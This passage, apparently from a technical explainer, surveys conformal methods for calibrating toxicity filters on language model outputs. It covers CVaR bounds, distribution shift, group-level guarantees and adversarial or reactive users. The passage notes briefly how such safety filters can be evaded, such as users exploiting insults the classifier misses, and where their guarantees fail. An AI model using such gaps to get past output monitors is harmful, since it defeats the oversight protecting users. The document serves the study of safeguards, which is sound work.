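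| 90 rated .02 and 10 rated .82 | .10 | .02 | .82 |

The second set looks better than the first when judged by the 90th percentile, because that measure doesn't reflect how bad the ratings above it are. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level β is the average of the worst 1 − β fraction of cases, so β = .9 gives the average of the worst tenth and β = 0 gives the ordinary mean.

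The rule from the first example doesn't work for CVaR, because CVaR isn't an average of separate losses. Whether a reply belongs to the worst tenth depends on the ratings of all the other replies.

### Calibrating a filter for the worst cases

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve this problem with a different calculation. Their method treats the language model and the classifier as black boxes and chooses only the threshold:

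1. The developer collects a sample of prompts and has the model write several candidate answers to each.
2. A classifier scores every candidate, and people rate it.
3. For each possible threshold, the program keeps the candidates that score below it and records the worst human rating among them. If none are left, it records zero.
4. For each threshold, it calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings across all prompts and adds a safety margin. The sum is an upper confidence bound on the true CVaR.
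5. It picks the loosest threshold at which this bound is within the limit, provided that the bound is also within the limit at every stricter threshold.

Once the filter is running, the program can return any candidate that scores below the threshold, such as the most informative one. The developer calibrated the threshold for the worst candidate that passes, and none of the others can be worse. If no candidate passes, the program abstains.

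The third step makes the method work even with a poor classifier. Suppose that one prompt has these four candidates:

| Classifier's score | Human rating | Worst rating if the filter keeps this candidate and all lower-scoring ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .05 | .1 | .1 |
| .20 | .6 | .6 |
| .40 | .2 | .6 |
| .70 | .9 | .9 |

The classifier ranks the second and third candidates in the wrong order, but the numbers in the last column still never fall as the threshold rises. A bad classifier therefore makes the threshold stricter and causes more answers to be rejected, but the bound still holds.

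The safety margin in the fourth step is *z*σ/√*n*, where *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence, σ measures how much the worst ratings vary, and *n* is the number of prompts. If σ is 1, the margin is .02 with 6,000 prompts and .16 with 100. For the same spread of ratings in the tail, σ is proportional to 1/(1 − β), so bounding the worst tenth requires a margin five times as large as bounding the worst half.

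The 95% probability applies to the random draw of calibration prompts. If many developers each drew their own sample and followed the method, about 95% or more would get a threshold whose true CVaR is within the limit. The others would get an unsafe threshold and could not tell from their calibration data.

The limit also needs to be chosen carefully. If β is .9 and the limit is .25, up to 2.5% of prompts could still get an answer with the worst possible rating of 1, provided the rest of the worst tenth had ratings of zero.

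### The experiment with simulated raters

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Llama 2 7B generated 40 answers to each, and the program removed low-quality answers and near-duplicates, keeping at most 32 per prompt. The researchers chose the threshold using 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

The "human" ratings came from the open classifier Detoxify, not from people. As the classifier, Chen and colleagues used three deliberately biased versions of Detoxify, which they made by retraining it on subsets consisting of the most and least toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset. The rank correlations of these versions with the original Detoxify were .57, .68 and .78, where 1 means that two classifiers put all answers in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

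With limits from .15 to .35, the CVaR on the test prompts stayed within the limit for all three classifiers, whether it covered the worst half, quarter or tenth. As the correlation rose, the program drew fewer answers on average before one passed, so a better classifier gives the same guarantee with less computation.

The experiment supports the mathematics but not the claim that people would find the published answers acceptable. Calibrating with real raters would also be expensive, since 6,000 prompts with up to 32 answers each could require rating 192,000 answers.

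To save computing, Chen and colleagues suggest drawing answers one at a time and returning the first that passes. But during calibration, a prompt with no passing candidate counted as an abstention with a rating of zero. A program that keeps drawing will eventually answer such a prompt, possibly with a toxic answer that the classifier underrates, and the calibration doesn't cover this case. To stay within the bound, the program should follow the calibration procedure and abstain when the candidates run out.

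### Sample size and the quality of the ratings

The margin *z*σ/√*n* relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows without limit. Chen and colleagues also offer two versions that are valid for any sample size, but both are stricter and reject more answers. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simpler version treats the highest 1.75% of ratings as if they were all 1. If the developer wants to bound the worst tenth of ratings, that 1.75% makes up about 17.5% of them, so the upper bound can't fall below about .175 however good the filter is.

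Developers may also want to add new ratings every week and recalculate the threshold each time. The usual guarantee covers a calibration set of one fixed size, and each recalculation adds another chance of an unlucky result. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a larger correction that keeps the guarantee valid at every sample size as the data accumulate.

Calibration treats the ratings as correct. Random mistakes usually make the filter stricter, because most replies are harmless. If 2 of 100 published replies are toxic and the raters get 5% of verdicts wrong at random, they will label about seven replies toxic. Systematic mistakes can have the opposite effect. If none of the raters recognise a coded insult, every reply that uses it counts as harmless, and the threshold may be too loose however many ratings the same people provide.

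### When the prompts change

Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. If a children's app calibrates its filter on requests for bedtime stories and users later start asking for horror stories, the guarantee no longer applies. It also no longer applies after the language model is updated, because the new version writes different answers.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates a limit on a classifier's false alarms and shows how much that limit can weaken when the distribution of legitimate cases changes. The limit rises from α to at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For example, if the distance is 0.1, a 5% limit rises to at most 15%. In practice, developers rarely know this distance.

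Larger changes have broken guarantees in experiments on other tasks. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates language models that judge which of two answers is better, with an error limit of 10%. When the calibration questions were easier than the test questions, the error rate reached 20%. When they were harder, it was 3.5% to 6.7%, so the system withheld more judgements than necessary. Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, and 14 of 16 exceeded their limit. Certified systems almost never exceeded it on new data from the same source.

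The remedy is to calibrate again on the new prompts. Monitoring can show a developer that this is necessary, but *ConformalGuard* points out that monitoring doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Single replies and groups of users

The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so a filter can meet a 5% limit even if one rare kind of request nearly always gets a toxic reply. Methods can offer separate guarantees for topics or groups, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each input is generally impossible with a finite sample.

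The same averaging can hide harm to one group. Suppose 90% of requests are in standard English and 10% are in a dialect, and the filter publishes a toxic reply to 1% of the standard English requests and 30% of the dialect requests. The overall rate is 3.9%, within a limit of 5%. If the dialect's share grows to 25%, the overall rate rises to about 8.3%, even though the rate for each group hasn't changed.

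In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) observed this with models that answer multiple-choice questions and abstain when unsure. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

A developer could tighten the overall limit until it protects every group, but protecting small groups requires a very strict limit. If a group sends 2% of the requests, guaranteeing it a rate of at most 5% requires an overall limit of 0.1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents, where failures in a rare but dangerous field of a command, such as the recipient of a payment, disappear among many harmless fields. It sets a separate threshold and limit for each type of field and pools the rarest types.

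Salem and colleagues similarly calibrate a threshold for each group and subgroup, and use the group's threshold when the subgroup's can't certify an answer. They divide the permitted chance of failure among the groups so that all the guarantees hold at once, which requires more data. For an error limit of 10% at 95% confidence, a single group needs at least 29 published answers without an error, while five groups need at least 44 each.

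On one set of science questions, two of the three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. The method also protects only the groups that the developer has thought of and can identify.

### Users who react to the filter

The filter can also change which prompts users send. If they learn that it misses a certain kind of insult, they can ask for that kind, and requests that were rare during calibration can become common within days.

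Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study such reactions using the example of a bank whose lending rules change how its customers behave. Their method starts with a threshold so strict that it is certainly safe, then loosens it in small steps, collecting new data after each one and adding a margin for the reaction that the next step might cause. They tested it on predictions of credit default. The method works only if a small change in the threshold causes a limited change in behaviour, and the developer has to estimate that limit. Users who share a successful trick online may react far more abruptly than borrowers.

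*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which makes no assumptions about the prompts. The program adjusts the threshold after every reply, lowering it when recent ratings are too bad and raising it when they are better than necessary. The paper proves that the CVaR of all the replies so far approaches the limit or falls below it, even if an adversary picks the prompts.

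In a test with Llama 3.2-3B, again with Detoxify in place of human raters, the CVaR stayed close to the limit of 0.1 while the answers became increasingly toxic. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, didn't break the limit either, but it was so strict that the model declined far more often than necessary.

This method needs a rating for every round, and its guarantee covers only the long run. After *T* rounds, the proven bound on the excess over the limit is proportional to 1/√*T*. For the worst 15% of cases, the paper's formula still allows an excess of more than .13 after 10,000 rounds, which is larger than the limit. The excess in the test was much smaller, but a developer would need millions of ratings to guarantee a small excess.

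A stronger promise would keep the risk among published outputs within the limit at all times. Kotte proves that no method that sometimes publishes can guarantee this when the data can change arbitrarily and the developer gets ratings only for published outputs, because the program has to publish something to find out whether it is still safe. This doesn't contradict the 2026 result on CVaR, which counts withheld outputs as harmless and allows periods when the risk exceeds the limit.

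The solution is to rate withheld outputs too. Kotte tested a monitor that does this and publishes only while the evidence supports the risk limit. It stayed within the limit in all 16 cases where the datasets differed, and in easier cases it still published 65% to 97% of outputs. In the 16 difficult cases, the risk without a filter was between .40 and .84 and the limit was .10, so any method that met the limit had to withhold at least a third of the outputs, and more than four fifths in the worst case.

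For toxicity, people would have to keep reading the replies that the filter blocks. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) avoids some abstentions by passing doubtful cases to a more cautious model or a person. It calibrates how often this happens, but it measures the remaining risk by the cautious model's own scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover risks that this model misses.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, change the generation step instead. They restrict the model's distribution to answers that score above a calibrated threshold, and also allow the model to abstain. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, this produced more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims afterwards, at the same level of risk. The program can only approximate the restricted distribution from a finite number of drafts,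 so the proof, which covers the exact distribution, applies to the program only in the limit of many samples.
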